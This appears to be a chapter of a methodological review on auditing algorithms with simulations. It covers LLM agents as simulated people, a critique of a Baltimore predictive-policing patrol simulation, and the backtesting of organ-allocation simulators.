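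Removing the race filter raised the interracial share of long-term relationships from 10.5% to 18.3%, an increase of 74%. It also reduced the total number of long-term relationships by almost 20%, because users found it harder to meet the partners they wanted. The number of interracial relationships therefore rose by less than their share did, around 40%.

Ionescu and colleagues also tested a campaign that fixed the site's norm at ignoring race. The campaign added 4 percentage points on its own, but less than 3 if the site had already removed its race filter. Users' preferences moved towards the site's norm while they were online and back towards society's when they dated offline, which made it harder for them to settle on anyone.

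Either side of the dispute could be right, depending on the society. Removing the filter had less effect where race was closely correlated with other traits, because users could filter by those traits instead. The campaign had the most effect where norms strongly influenced preferences. Many of the model's settings come from published research, including how often couples meet, but no source is listed for the 2% by which each interaction changes a preference. A platform could estimate that figure by comparing the same users' choices before and after it changes its filters.

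### Language models as simulated people

Supporters of language-model agents point to the weaknesses of the alternatives. *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* (2026) argues that the rule-based utility functions in ordinary simulations represent people with quite limited realism. A language model can react to situations the programmer never wrote a rule for. In Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico*, the researcher Anthis adds that society is changing quickly and social science needs tools that can keep pace.

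The best evidence for using language models to simulate people's responses comes from *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They then asked GPT-4 to answer as those participants would, and compared the simulated effects with the real ones. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation remained high for studies that were unpublished at the model's training cutoff, so the model can't simply have memorised the results. It was lower for a second set of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to that of experts' pooled forecasts.

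GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the effects, an error that correlation doesn't measure. If three policies reduce offending by 2, 4 and 6%, predictions of 4, 8 and 12% correlate perfectly with the true effects. These predictions rank the policies correctly, but the size of an effect can change a simulation's result. In the two-area example, doubling the deterrent effect moved the long-run split from 80/20 to 60/40.

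Training language models on human data helps them predict how people respond. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. For studies outside the training data, their best model's predictions matched the distribution of human answers 36% more closely. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, found that performance on most opinion and behaviour tasks also improves as models get larger. One exception was simulating human risk aversion, which didn't improve noticeably with size, even after extra training on models of up to 8 billion parameters. This is a particular problem for patrol audits, because deterrence depends on how offenders weigh the risk of arrest.

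Most of these studies test single answers, whereas an audit needs agents that interact for months. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 models in five interactive settings with known human results, over 9,115 runs. In one game, four players each receive 20 points a round and decide how much to put into a common pool. Every point in the pool gives each player 0.4 points, so the group gains from a contribution but the contributor loses. People typically start by contributing about half and contribute less as the game goes on. Eight of the eleven models compared began close to the human level, but none ended close to it. A feedback audit depends mainly on where behaviour ends up, so a match in the first round is weak evidence that a model is suitable for one.

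Trivial changes sometimes had large effects. Swapping the order in which the prompt listed two actions reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Such changes had a detectable effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, but an auditor wouldn't know in advance which ones mattered.

Bin Tareaf also checked whether the models respond to incentives or repeat famous results. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, but in the altered version it paid the responder 40 points, so a responder should refuse anything less. Only the one model specifically trained to reason set its minimum acceptable offer correctly for the new payoff. Two others moved theirs in the wrong direction. All 12 models could run on a single consumer graphics card, so stronger ones may well do better. The test is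 still worth repeating with any model meant to play an offender, since deterrence depends on offenders responding to a changed payoff.

A simulation can match people's average behaviour even when its simulated people are too similar to one another. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a repeated game that a large group of people had already played. In each round, each of 625 players on a grid chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours or take advantage of them. The best-matching model reproduced the early fall in cooperation and its later levelling off. But its agents' individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 0.069, compared with 0.170 among the humans, and the agents reacted differently from the humans to what their neighbours had done. Making a fifth of the agents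 choose at random improved the match in some respects but did not correct the agents' decision rules.

A simulation whose offenders vary too little can greatly exaggerate deterrence. Suppose each offender stops once the chance of arrest passes a personal limit, the limits follow a bell curve with an average of 30%, and extra patrols raise the chance of arrest from 20% to 40%. The patrols would stop about 44% of offenders if the limits varied as much as the humans' cooperation rates, but about 85% if the limits varied as little as the model's rates.

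The model can also change during an audit. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, asked agents whether they would give money to a partner they knew nothing about. The share who gave rose from about 60 to 93% within days, although the provider hadn't changed the model's name. The direction of effects was steadier. For example, a report that the partner had behaved selfishly still reduced giving. Wording also mattered. Agents took the size of the group into account when a report included a percentage, but the tests didn't detect this when it gave only a count. An auditor should therefore use a model whose weights can be stored, and present each important fact in more than one form.

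In Wu and Xiao's simpler, rule-based simulations, when each victim of selfish behaviour told four others, the share of decisions that this gossip could inform fell from 75% to 1.3% as the population grew a hundredfold. If offenders learn about patrols from each other, simulating a smaller city to save computing time could greatly overstate how quickly the news spreads.

Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, consider simulated answers too unreliable to replace people but useful alongside them. One version of this approach uses a small human sample to correct a large set of predictions. A model might predict that 30% of 10,000 rejected loan applicants would apply again. The bank follows up 400 of them, for whom the model predicted 32%, and finds that 22% did. Subtracting this 10-point error from 30% gives an estimate of 20% for the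 whole group. This seems the most sensible way to use language models in an audit for now. Auditors can also use them to find reactions they hadn't thought of, but should estimate the size of each reaction from data on real people wherever possible.

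## Running the simulation: the Baltimore patrol audit

Baltimore's police began using predictive tools around 2018 without first getting an independent evaluation. The city's neighbourhoods are largely segregated, and the death of Freddie Gray in police custody in 2015 had led to protests and riots. Semsar and colleagues simulated the effects of PredPol and hot spot policing there. Their study is a useful example because they had to make nearly every choice an auditor faces once the model is built, and they explained most of their choices.

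### The city, the algorithms and the settings

The crimes come from Baltimore's public file of Part 1 crimes, a US police category for serious offences such as homicide, robbery, aggravated assault, burglary and theft. Each record gives the crime's type, time and place. The researchers left out crimes in non-residential areas and, according to the preprint by Semsar and colleagues, in the three neighbourhoods where neither Black nor White residents were the largest group.

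The simulation ran for 300 days, from 1 January to 27 October 2019. Each algorithm started with the recorded crimes of 2018 to learn from, then allocated officers every day. An officer had a 50% chance of detecting each crime in their neighbourhood. Semsar and colleagues call this an agent-based model, but it is a very simple one, because the officers only detect crime at random and no residents or offenders react to them.

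The audit covered PredPol and two versions of kernel density estimation (KDE), one using the latest month of records and the other a year. Each algorithm ran in eight settings, which combined 40 or 400 officers, a reporting rate of 0 or 0.4, and either all crimes or only aggravated assaults. Each algorithm ran 20 times in each setting, for a total of 480 runs in the main study.

Baltimore has roughly 280 neighbourhoods, so 40 officers leave at least 240 of them without a patrol on any given day. Crime in those neighbourhoods enters the records only if someone reports it.

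### Better on average but getting worse

Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in 7 of the 8 settings and came second in the other. It had the smallest racial gap in police-to-crime ratio in 6 settings and the smallest racial gap in police share in 5. It also spread officers most evenly between neighbourhoods in 6 settings, and the one-year KDE did so in the other 2. The one-month KDE spread them least evenly in all 8.

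The counts are easier to judge than the percentages, because with only eight settings, each one changes a percentage by 12.5 points. The settings are also not independent, since they all cover the same city and the same part of 2019, and the assaults are a subset of all crimes. Something unusual about Baltimore that year could therefore have pushed several results in the same direction.

On average, PredPol detected 13.1 percentage points more of the crimes than the one-month KDE, but only 1.3 points more than the one-year KDE. Giving KDE a year of records instead of a month therefore closed about 90% of the gap. A department could get most of PredPol's advantage in detecting crime by using older records in its existing maps. In Baltimore, however, the one-year KDE had the largest racial gap in police share in 6 settings and in police-to-crime ratio in 7.

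The size of the racial differences is harder to interpret. PredPol's gap in police share was smaller than the one-year KDE's by 0.0003 on average. With 400 officers, that is about an eighth of an officer per neighbourhood, compared with an average of 1.4 officers per neighbourhood. PredPol's ratio gap was smaller by 3.37, which seems very large for a measure where 1 means proportionate policing.

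The small constant that the program adds to each count may explain much of that. On a typical day most neighbourhoods have no recorded crime, so their ratios depend heavily on the constant. Suppose 40 officers are on duty, the city has 15 assaults, and one officer is in a neighbourhood with none. That neighbourhood's ratio is 1.8 if the constant is 1 and 42 if it is 0.01. An auditor could largely avoid this problem by calculating the ratio from a month of crimes and patrols.

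Settings with a more even spread of officers also had higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.98 between the Gini coefficient of officers and the share of crimes detected. But 400 officers both cover more neighbourhoods and detect more crime than 40, so this correlation doesn't show that a city would find more crime by spreading out its existing patrols. When Semsar and colleagues grouped the results by number of officers, crime type and algorithm, the correlation averaged −0.61 and varied widely between groups. Racial gaps had little relation to accuracy either way.

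The averages also hide how the measures changed during the run. The table shows the number of settings, out of eight, in which each measure got worse over the 300 days.

| Measure that got worse | PredPol | One-year KDE | One-month KDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenness between neighbourhoods | 8 (100%) | 3 (37.5%) | 6 (75%) |
| Racial gap in police-to-crime ratio | 6 (75%) | 6 (75%) | 4 (50%) |
| Racial gap in police share | 4 (50%) | 2 (25%) | 2 (25%) |
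| Share of crimes detected | 5 (62.5%) | 3 (37.5%) | 6 (75%) |

(In the results on detection, Semsar and colleagues attribute both 75% and 37.5% to the one-month KDE. The lower figure must belong to the one-year version.)

PredPol's patrols became less even in every setting. It was the most accurate algorithm in 4 settings on the first day, but the one-year KDE was the most accurate in 6 on the last day. A city that planned to use the system for several years should care more about the last day than about the average, though accuracy on a single day is noisy when there are only a few assaults to detect.

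The one-year KDE probably changed slowly because it used records from 2018 for much longer than the one-month KDE, which by the end of January was using only data from simulated patrols and reports. A one-year moving window still contains about two months of 2018 records on the final day of the simulation. Semsar and colleagues give a formula with this window, but they also write that the one-year KDE used all available records, in which case it kept all of 2018 throughout.

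Their comparisons of speed rank the algorithms by the absolute slope of each trend, so a gap that closes quickly counts the same as one that opens just as quickly. By this measure, the one-month KDE had the fastest trend of racial bias in police share in 5 settings. But that gap widened in only 2 settings, so in at least 3 of the 5 the fast trend was an improvement.

### Which neighbourhoods gained patrols

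Over the run, PredPol's patrols mostly shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it learned from aggravated assaults, and towards White neighbourhoods when it learned from all crimes. The shift towards White neighbourhoods was a change over time, and Black neighbourhoods still received more policing on average in most simulations.

Semsar and colleagues count a neighbourhood as over-policed if its share of officers exceeds its share of crime. In the assault settings, Downtown, which is mostly White, was over-policed most often, but the other nine neighbourhoods in the top ten were Black. With all crimes, PredPol mainly over-policed White neighbourhoods, such as Canton and Mount Vernon, while the two versions of KDE, using the same records, mainly over-policed Black ones. Sandtown-Winchester, a Black neighbourhood, was the only one that all three algorithms commonly over-policed.

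The records explain part of the reversal. Among the five neighbourhoods with the most crime before the simulation began, the White ones accounted for a much larger percentage of all crimes than of assaults. But the records can't be the whole explanation, because the algorithms also placed officers differently on the first day, before any feedback.

Semsar and colleagues present the shift towards White neighbourhoods as evidence against the common assumption that these systems are biased only against Black neighbourhoods, an assumption they trace to the Oakland study. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the Oakland simulation used drug crimes, which are not Part 1 crimes and which police mostly discover themselves. PredPol might well have shifted patrols in a different direction if it had been trained on Baltimore's drug arrests. Auditors should use the crime types that the department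 intends to put into the system, and repeat the simulation if the department later adds another.

### How many runs are enough

More runs give a more reliable average but take more computing time. Semsar and colleagues chose 20 runs in advance. FairSense, the framework by She and colleagues, instead determines when to stop during the simulation.

After *m* runs of one setting, let *x̄* be the average unfairness over the runs and *s* its standard deviation, which measures how much the runs differ. FairSense stops once

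1.96 × *s* / (*x̄* × √*m*) < 0.05.

The quantity *s*/√*m* is the standard error, the typical distance between the average of *m* runs and the average of infinitely many. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error, and dividing by *x̄* expresses that margin as a fraction of the average. The program therefore stops when the margin is below 5% of the average.

Suppose the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2. A margin of 5% is then 0.025, so we need

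√*m* > 1.96 × 0.2 / 0.025 = 15.68.

Squaring gives 245.9, so the auditor needs 246 runs. Halving the margin from 5% to 2.5% would take four times as many, or 984. Twenty runs would leave a margin of about 17.5%.

Twenty runs may still have been enough in Baltimore. They satisfy the rule if the standard deviation is below about 11% of the average, which is plausible for a citywide measure. In their own policing simulation, She and colleagues needed 2,304 runs for 105 combinations of assumptions, or about 22 each. But results for a single neighbourhood usually vary more than citywide ones, so an auditor who wants to name the places at risk of over-policing will probably need more runs.

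The rule requires too many runs when the average is close to zero. If a signed racial gap averages 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the rule requires more than 600,000 runs. The auditor should then instead set a margin in the measure's own units. At that standard deviation, a margin of 0.025 requires 246 runs, whatever the average is.

The rule can also stop the runs too early. If the first three runs happened to give 0.50, 0.51 and 0.50, their standard deviation would be small enough to satisfy the rule, even if later runs would range from 0.1 to 0.9. Requiring a minimum of perhaps 30 runs would make this unlikely.

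A precise average doesn't reveal rare outcomes either. If patrols become extremely concentrated in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that 20 runs will include no such case. Semsar and colleagues averaged the numbers of officers and detections in each neighbourhood over the 20 runs. If they calculated the fairness measures from those averages, as their description suggests, the results could look more even than any single run.

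An auditor who wants to rank algorithms can use fewer runs by testing them all on the same random draws in each run, so that the same crimes go unreported for every algorithm. For example, PredPol and KDE might have gaps of 0.46 and 0.50 in one run, and 0.65 and 0.70 in another. The gaps differ a lot between the runs, but PredPol's lead stays at 0.04 to 0.05. The Baltimore program partly does this, since it draws the reported crimes separately, saves them to a file and gives that file to the patrol simulation. However, if all 20 runs used the same file, they would understate how much results vary with who happens to report a crime.

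### Which findings survived other reporting rates

Semsar and colleagues also ran the simulation with reporting rates of 0.2 and 0.6, again 20 times each, and combined the results with those for 0 and 0.4. PredPol was still more accurate, detecting 27.5% more crimes than the one-month KDE and 4.6% more than the one-year KDE. These are relative differences, so they are not comparable with the percentage points above. PredPol's racial gaps were about 5% smaller than the one-month KDE's and 10 to 12% smaller than the one-year KDE's.

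PredPol's advantage in evenness over the one-year KDE mostly disappeared. Its Gini coefficients were only 0.2 to 0.3% lower, and the ranking reversed when nobody reported crime. That difference is too small to be a good reason for a city to choose either algorithm.

The findings about speed were the least reliable. The one-year KDE's evenness changed most slowly at every reporting rate, but the results only partly support the abstract's broader conclusion that predictive policing amplifies bias more quickly than hot spot policing. Of the four fairness measures, PredPol changed fastest on two and the one-month KDE on the other two. Semsar and colleagues acknowledge that their results on the speed of racial bias do not hold across reporting rates. Since the one-month KDE imitates hot spot policing more closely, they have not really shown that PredPol would increase racial bias faster than Baltimore's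 usual method.

They did not vary the detection probability, which stayed at 0.5 in every run. She and colleagues' results suggest that this assumption deserved at least as much attention as the reporting rate. FairSense fits a regression to the simulated results:

unfairness = Σ *βᵢpᵢ* + Σ *βᵢⱼpᵢpⱼ* + error.

Each *pᵢ* is the value of one assumption, and its coefficient *βᵢ* shows how much unfairness changes with it. The products in the second sum allow for pairs of assumptions whose combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The program then calculates how much of the variation in unfairness each term accounts for.

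In the policing simulation, the share of incidents that police discovered outside hot spots accounted for 69% of the variation, the share they discovered inside hot spots for 5%, and the distance over which a hot spot's patrols had an effect for almost none. Based on the coefficients, discovering 10 percentage points more incidents outside hot spots reduced the largest rise in unfairness by about 3.5 points, while discovering 10 points more inside them increased it by about 1.3 points.

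These percentages depend on the ranges the analyst chooses. The researchers let discovery vary by 30 points outside hot spots and 20 points inside, so part of the 69% reflects the wider range. They also used a single forecasting model and always marked 50 hot spots, so the ranking could not include either choice.

Design choices accounted for most of the variation in the other two cases. In a lending simulation, the choice between maximising profit and equalising approval rates among creditworthy applicants accounted for 77% of the variation, and the profit-maximising lender was fairer over time. In a simulation of scores that estimate a patient's risk of opioid addiction, the choice of machine-learning model accounted for 97% of the variation in the gap between men's and women's average scores. A developer can change the model or the lender's objective, but has much less control over how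 many crimes police notice.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten assumptions with two values each give 1,024 combinations. FairSense can use a covering array, a small set of combinations chosen so that every pair of values appears together at least once. Twelve combinations are enough for those ten assumptions. In the policing case, this method cut the number of combinations from 105 to 35 and the computing time from about 119 hours to 40, and still ranked the factors in the same order. It could miss a harm that appears only when three assumptions have particular values together, so the auditor should use some of the time saved to test the combinations that seem most worrying.

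A sensible next step for the Baltimore audit would be to run the comparison with detection probabilities of 0.05 and 0.2 as well as 0.5. If PredPol still came out ahead, a city could rely on the ranking much more than it can now.

### Why 300 days

Semsar and colleagues wanted a run long enough for feedback to appear but short enough that the city would not change much. Over several years, residents move, crime patterns shift and people become more or less willing to call the police. In a very long run, patrols might favour one group and later another, and an average over the whole period could show no bias. The researchers also point out that changes in underlying crime would make it hard to attribute a trend to feedback.

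Those are good reasons to be careful with a long run, but the ranking at 300 days may not hold in a longer one. Suppose, hypothetically, that PredPol's Gini coefficient starts at 0.50 and rises by 0.0004 a day, while KDE's starts at 0.60 and rises by 0.0001 a day. Over 300 days PredPol is more even, with an average of 0.56 against about 0.62. But KDE becomes the more even system after 333 days, and over 1,000 days it also has the lower average, at 0.65 against 0.70. These linear trends could not continue forever, since a Gini coefficient cannot exceed 1. Semsar and colleagues expect that PredPol and the one-year KDE might change places in a longer simulation.

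The racial gaps have a similar problem. The gaps that narrowed did so because patrols were shifting from one group towards the other, and the simulation ended too soon to show whether those gaps would reopen in the opposite direction.

Three hundred days is also too short to cover a full seasonal cycle. The run started in winter and ended in October, so, for instance, a summer rise in thefts around Downtown could look like a trend towards White neighbourhoods even without feedback. Semsar and colleagues suspect that seasons affected their results, but all eight settings include feedback, so they had no run without it to compare the trends with.

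A control run would have helped distinguish seasonal effects from feedback. The same algorithm could receive every crime from the previous day, regardless of where officers had been, so its allocations would follow the seasons but could not reinforce themselves. Starting additional runs in April and July would be another easy check, because a seasonal pattern would appear at a different point in each run.

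For longer periods, the auditor could generate artificial crime at constant rates and run the system for five or ten simulated years. This would show where the feedback leads if nothing else changes, but it would not predict what Baltimore would look like in 2029. An audit of a system that the city expects to keep for years should include both kinds of run.

### Records in place of true crimes

The simulation treats Baltimore's recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened. Semsar and colleagues accept that this is untrue and that past policing may have biased the records. The assumption also counts underreporting twice. Suppose a neighbourhood has 100 crimes and the police learn of 40. The simulation treats those 40 as the total, applies a reporting rate of 0.4, and passes on only 16 as reports. The simulated department therefore has far less information than the real one, which makes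 its patrols matter more and probably exaggerates the feedback.

The reporting rate of 0.4 is an average over crime types, which Semsar and colleagues weighted by how common each type was in Baltimore. It is less suitable for settings with only aggravated assaults, since victims nationally report more than half of those. The extra runs at 0.6 are probably a better guide there. Every run used the same reporting rate in all neighbourhoods, so none could reproduce the kind of error found in Bogotá.

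Crimes that were both detected and reported may also have entered the records twice, since Semsar and colleagues do not describe removing duplicates. This would exaggerate the feedback, because only neighbourhoods with officers would have duplicates.

Anyone who reuses the published code should give each crime an ID number and check that no number appears twice in the history. Even if the code does create duplicates, they can't explain every result. Four of the eight settings have no reported crimes and therefore no duplicates, and PredPol's patrols became less even in all four.

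The dates of the data are also inconsistent. Semsar and colleagues describe the 207,447 records as covering 2019 and 2020, their preprint gives 2019 to 2022, and both versions elsewhere mention 2018 and 2019. *Crime Data*, which describes a similar Baltimore file, lists 148,653 records from 2018 to July 2021, or about 42,000 a year. *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing*, another simulation of patrols in Baltimore, used just over 145,000 records from 2017 to 2019, or about 48,000 a year. At those rates, 207,447 records would take four to five years to accumulate, so they cannot cover only two years.

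The file most likely covers 2018 to 2022, because the algorithms needed records from 2018 to make their first forecasts and the researchers downloaded the file in March 2023. The mistake probably did little harm, since the patrol simulation did not need records of crimes after October 2019. But anyone trying to reproduce the study would need the right years, so an audit report should give the first and last date of every file it uses.

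### Patrols that deter nobody

When a simulation replays real crimes, the modeller doesn't have to invent where burglaries cluster or how soon one follows another, because the records already contain those patterns. But the crimes of 2019 then happen at the same times and places no matter where the simulated officers go.

Trials of predictive policing give mixed evidence on how much this matters. Akpinar and colleagues cite a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no statistical evidence of reduced crime in the targeted places, and one in Pittsburgh that reported a 34% drop in serious violent crime in temporary hot spots. Replaying past crimes would be a reasonable approximation if Baltimore resembled Shreveport. If it resembled Pittsburgh, officers sent to a hot spot with 100 simulated violent crimes would face about 66, and would have fewer to detect and record.

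The replayed crimes also reflect where Baltimore's real officers were in 2019. Suppose heavy patrols kept robberies low in one neighbourhood that year. The simulation would not penalise an algorithm for moving those officers elsewhere, because the robberies they prevented are not in the file it replays.

Semsar and colleagues acknowledge that they also left out officers' extra vigilance in areas with a high forecast, which would work in the opposite direction. We can't tell which effect would be larger in Baltimore. To test whether the ranking depends on these effects, an auditor could replay the same crimes while varying the share of nearby crimes each officer prevents from zero to about a third, and repeat the runs with higher detection probabilities in the hot spots. The simulation would still omit the crimes that real patrols prevented in 2019. Including them would require a model that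 generates crime instead of replaying it.

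## Checking the model against past data

The usual test of a simulation is a backtest, which runs the model over a past period and compares its output with the records of that period. The result is easier to interpret if the auditor has already checked the model's parts, so it is best to work through the checks in this order:

| Check | What a pass shows |
|---|---|
| Is the code correct? | The program follows the rules its designers wrote down. |
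| Do the inputs resemble the real population? | The simulation starts from realistic people and events. |
| Does each behavioural rule predict individual decisions? | The rules describe how people chose under past conditions. |
| Does the whole model reproduce several patterns at once? | The parts work together well enough to imitate the period behind the model. |
| Does it also reproduce a period outside the calibration data? | The match does not depend on the peculiarities of one period. |

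Checking models against past data is most developed in organ allocation, largely because the records there are good. The US registry covers every donor, waiting patient and transplant recipient in the country.

### How organ-allocation simulators work

An organ-allocation simulator steps through the events of a past period. Patients join the waiting list, their health changes, and some die or become too ill for surgery. When a donor organ arrives, the program removes incompatible patients and ranks the others under whichever allocation policy the researchers want to test. It then offers the organ to one patient after another, and the chance that a patient accepts is

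P(accept) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)).

Each *x* is a fact about the patient or donor, such as the patient's urgency or the donor's age. Researchers estimate each *b* from past decisions. A random draw then determines whether the patient accepts. If nobody accepts within a set number of offers, the organ goes unused. Recipients leave the list but can return if the transplant fails.

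Liver offers are often refused. Half of accepted US livers were placed within about four offers, but the average was 23 (Pyke, Weaver and colleagues, 2018, *Update and Validation of LSAM*). LSAM, the Liver Simulated Allocation Model, comes from the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which runs simulations for the committees that write US allocation policy. *Background and Methodology in Simulation Analysis* (Weaver and Pyke, 2023) classifies SRTR's newer simulator, OASim, as agent-based because it represents every patient and donor individually.

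Even with excellent records, modellers have to invent some patients' histories. A patient who received lungs in 2017 may not get them in the simulation, and nobody knows how long she would have lived without them. *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* (Shin, Tunc and colleagues, 2026) fills this gap by copying the remaining time on the list and the reason for leaving it from a patient with similar estimated survival who never had a transplant. *A discrete event simulator for policy evaluation in deceased-donor liver allocation* (De Ferrante, de Rosner-Van Rosmalen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method for Eurotransplant, which allocates organs in eight European countries, and repeats the matching with different patients to see how much the choice affects the results. The method can only match on facts in the registry. If doctors turned down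 organs for one of two patients with similar records because she seemed frail, her history would be a poor substitute for the other's.

### The code and the inputs

Checking the code is easiest when the correct output is already known. De Ferrante and colleagues exported Eurotransplant's real ranked lists for 500 randomly chosen donors and wrote automatic tests to confirm that the simulator put the patients in exactly the same order. Other checks are possible when there is no known output to compare against. In *A discrete time simulation model for kidney allocation in Germany*, Kakavand, Coemans and colleagues (2026) followed individual simulated patients, tried extreme settings, and cross-checked the part that predicts removals from the waiting list by programming it a second time.

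A modeller can use real people as inputs or generate artificial ones. Shin and colleagues replay 10,279 patients and 8,289 donors as they appeared in the records of 2017 to 2019, so the inputs are necessarily realistic for those years. Kakavand and colleagues start with the real German waiting list and then add artificial patients, drawing each one's age, blood group and region separately from the registry.

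Drawing each characteristic separately is reasonable when the characteristics are nearly unrelated, as Kakavand and colleagues found. It would be a mistake in a segregated city. If two equally large districts are 80% and 20% Black, drawing race and district separately would make both half Black. The citywide totals would still be right, but a racial gap in patrols between the two districts would disappear from the simulation. An auditor should therefore check the combinations of characteristics that the audit's question depends on.

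### Predicting individual decisions

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model predicts responses to organ offers, because hospitals decline nearly all of them. In the US data, a rule that always predicted refusal would be right about 98% of the time. Wood, Mogul and colleagues (2021) instead used the AUC in *Liver Simulated Allocation Model Does Not Accurately Predict Organ Offer Decisions*. The AUC is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen accepted offer a higher probability of acceptance than a randomly chosen declined one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

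A study compared LSAM's predictions with real decisions from July 2013 to June 2016. Outside the most urgent category, the AUC was 0.922 for teenagers and 0.898 for adults, but only 0.807 for children aged 2 to 11 and 0.781 for infants. (The abstract gives the adult figure as 0.898 in one sentence and 0.922 in another.) For infants in the most urgent category, it was 0.618, not much better than guessing. Children received only about 4% of all offers, so testing all age groups together would have hidden the weaker predictions for young children.

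This failure matters because policymakers use LSAM to judge how new rules would affect children. De Ferrante and colleagues responded by estimating separate acceptance rules for children in their own simulator, which then produced an average of 418 transplants for children over four years, compared with 424 in reality.

Even if the AUC is good, the auditor should also check that average predicted and actual acceptance rates agree. Halving every predicted chance of acceptance would leave the AUC unchanged, because the offers would stay in the same order, but simulated organs would go through many more refusals. The equivalent in a patrol audit would be to compare the rule for officers' movements with logs of where they went, like those from Plainfield.

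### Why matching totals is not enough

Different mechanisms can produce the same totals. Suppose surgeons transplant 90 out of 100 donated organs. One modeller thinks the other 10 ran out of time. In her model, every patient has a 10% chance of accepting an offer, and an organ becomes unusable after 22 offers. Another modeller thinks those 10 organs have a defect that makes everyone refuse them, and that each patient has a 30% chance of accepting any other organ.

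| | Time runs out | Defective organs |
|---|---|---|
| Unused organs, limit of 22 offers | 10 | 10 |
| Average offers needed to place an organ | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| Unused organs, limit of 44 offers | 1 | 10 |

Both models fit the totals, but they lead to different conclusions about whether a city should pay for better storage that allows twice as many offers. The storage would save nine organs in one model and none in the other. The average number of offers shows which model is closer to the truth, so a backtest should compare several patterns. The test is much stronger if the modeller hasn't already used those patterns to set the parameters.

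The US lung model is a good example of how impressive figures can contain less evidence than they seem to. Shin and colleagues adjusted six parameters to match four targets, which were the number of offers before acceptance, the waiting time until transplant, the number of unused organs and the number of patients still waiting at the end. Their results for 2017 to 2019 were very close to the records:

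| Outcome | Actual | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants | 7,352 | 7,345 |
| Unused organs | 622 | 621 |
| Patients removed without a transplant | 1,607 | 1,621 |
| Deaths on the waiting list | 516 | 507 |
| Patients still waiting | 1,320 | 1,333 |

The simulator was calibrated to match the numbers of unused organs and patients still waiting. The supply of organs is fixed, so once the number of unused organs matches, the number of transplants must match too. The number of patients is also nearly fixed, so the number removed without a transplant can't differ much from the real number. Deaths are a better test, but the simulator still follows a patient's real history where it can. Someone who died on the list in 2018 will apparently die on the same date in the simulation unless she receives lungs first.

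The simulation matches the ages of real recipients less well. A chi-squared test comparing the numbers of simulated and real patients in each age group gives a p-value far below 0.001. Shin and colleagues report 0.95, which would mean no sign of a difference, but the test gives that value only if one enters percentages instead of the patient numbers it requires. The simulation gave 2,204 transplants to people aged 65 to 74, compared with 2,439 in reality, and about 12% too many to people under 50. It also had 40 deaths among patients aged 35 to 49, compared with 60 in reality. These errors matter to anyone using the model to study how a policy treats different age groups.

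The German kidney model has a similar problem with totals. Kakavand and colleagues ran it five times over the years 2006 to 2016, and the median run had 19,517 transplants, exactly as many as the registry. But the number of transplanted kidneys was an input to the model, so this total could hardly have been far off. The size of the waiting list at the end is more informative, and the model overestimated it by only 0.9% (11,828 patients instead of 11,722). It underestimated removals for death or poor health by 3.5%. Although the list was close to the right size, the median recipient in the model waited 6.95 years from the start of dialysis, over a year longer than the actual 5.81 years.

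The model also made errors for particular age groups. Children were 6.4% of simulated recipients in the main allocation programme, compared with 5.1% in the registry. The model produced slightly too many recipients aged exactly 65 and too few who were older. The errors around age 65 matter because Kakavand and colleagues used the model to study the effect of abolishing the European Senior Program, which gives kidneys from donors aged 65 or over mainly to recipients in the same age group.

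Without the programme, the median wait for those older recipients rose from 4.33 to 6.97 years in the simulation. An increase is believable, since they lost their privileged access to older kidneys. For recipients aged 18 to 64, the wait fell from 7.86 to 7.17 years, a change smaller than the model's overall error in waiting times. The size of these effects is doubtful because abolishing the programme also changes what happens at 65, where the model is already inaccurate, so its errors may not cancel out between the two simulations.

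Errors can also cancel out in a total. De Ferrante and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 2016 to 2019 and accepted the model for an outcome if the real figure lay within the middle 95% of runs. The model passed for total deaths on the waiting list, with an average of 1,636 and a range of 1,582 to 1,690, compared with 1,686 in reality. But it produced 27% too few deaths among patients with top international priority, 123 instead of 169, and 12% too many among those with the lowest urgency scores. A noisy model has wider ranges and so passes this test more easily, which is a reason to report the size of each error as well.

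De Ferrante and colleagues traced part of the error to cancelled acceptances. Their simulator treats every acceptance as final, but hospitals sometimes cancel, and the liver then goes to someone else at short notice. They found 241 such livers, most of which went to less urgent patients. They left cancellations out of the simulator because these affect less than 4% of transplants and follow no fixed rule. That seems reasonable for studying ordinary allocation rules, but not for studying a policy meant to save the most urgent patients.

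### Comparing mechanisms directly

Researchers can build several versions of a model and compare how well each fits past data. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) did this in *simKAP* for kidney allocation in Australia. About 25% of kidneys there go to patients through a national ranking, and the rest go to patients in the donor's state. A version that always gave the kidney to the top-ranked patient sent 45% through the national ranking. Adding refusals brought that share closer to the real one, and adding a waiting list that patients join and leave improved the overall fit further. The full version matched waiting times best in 20 of 21 patient groups, with children again the exception.

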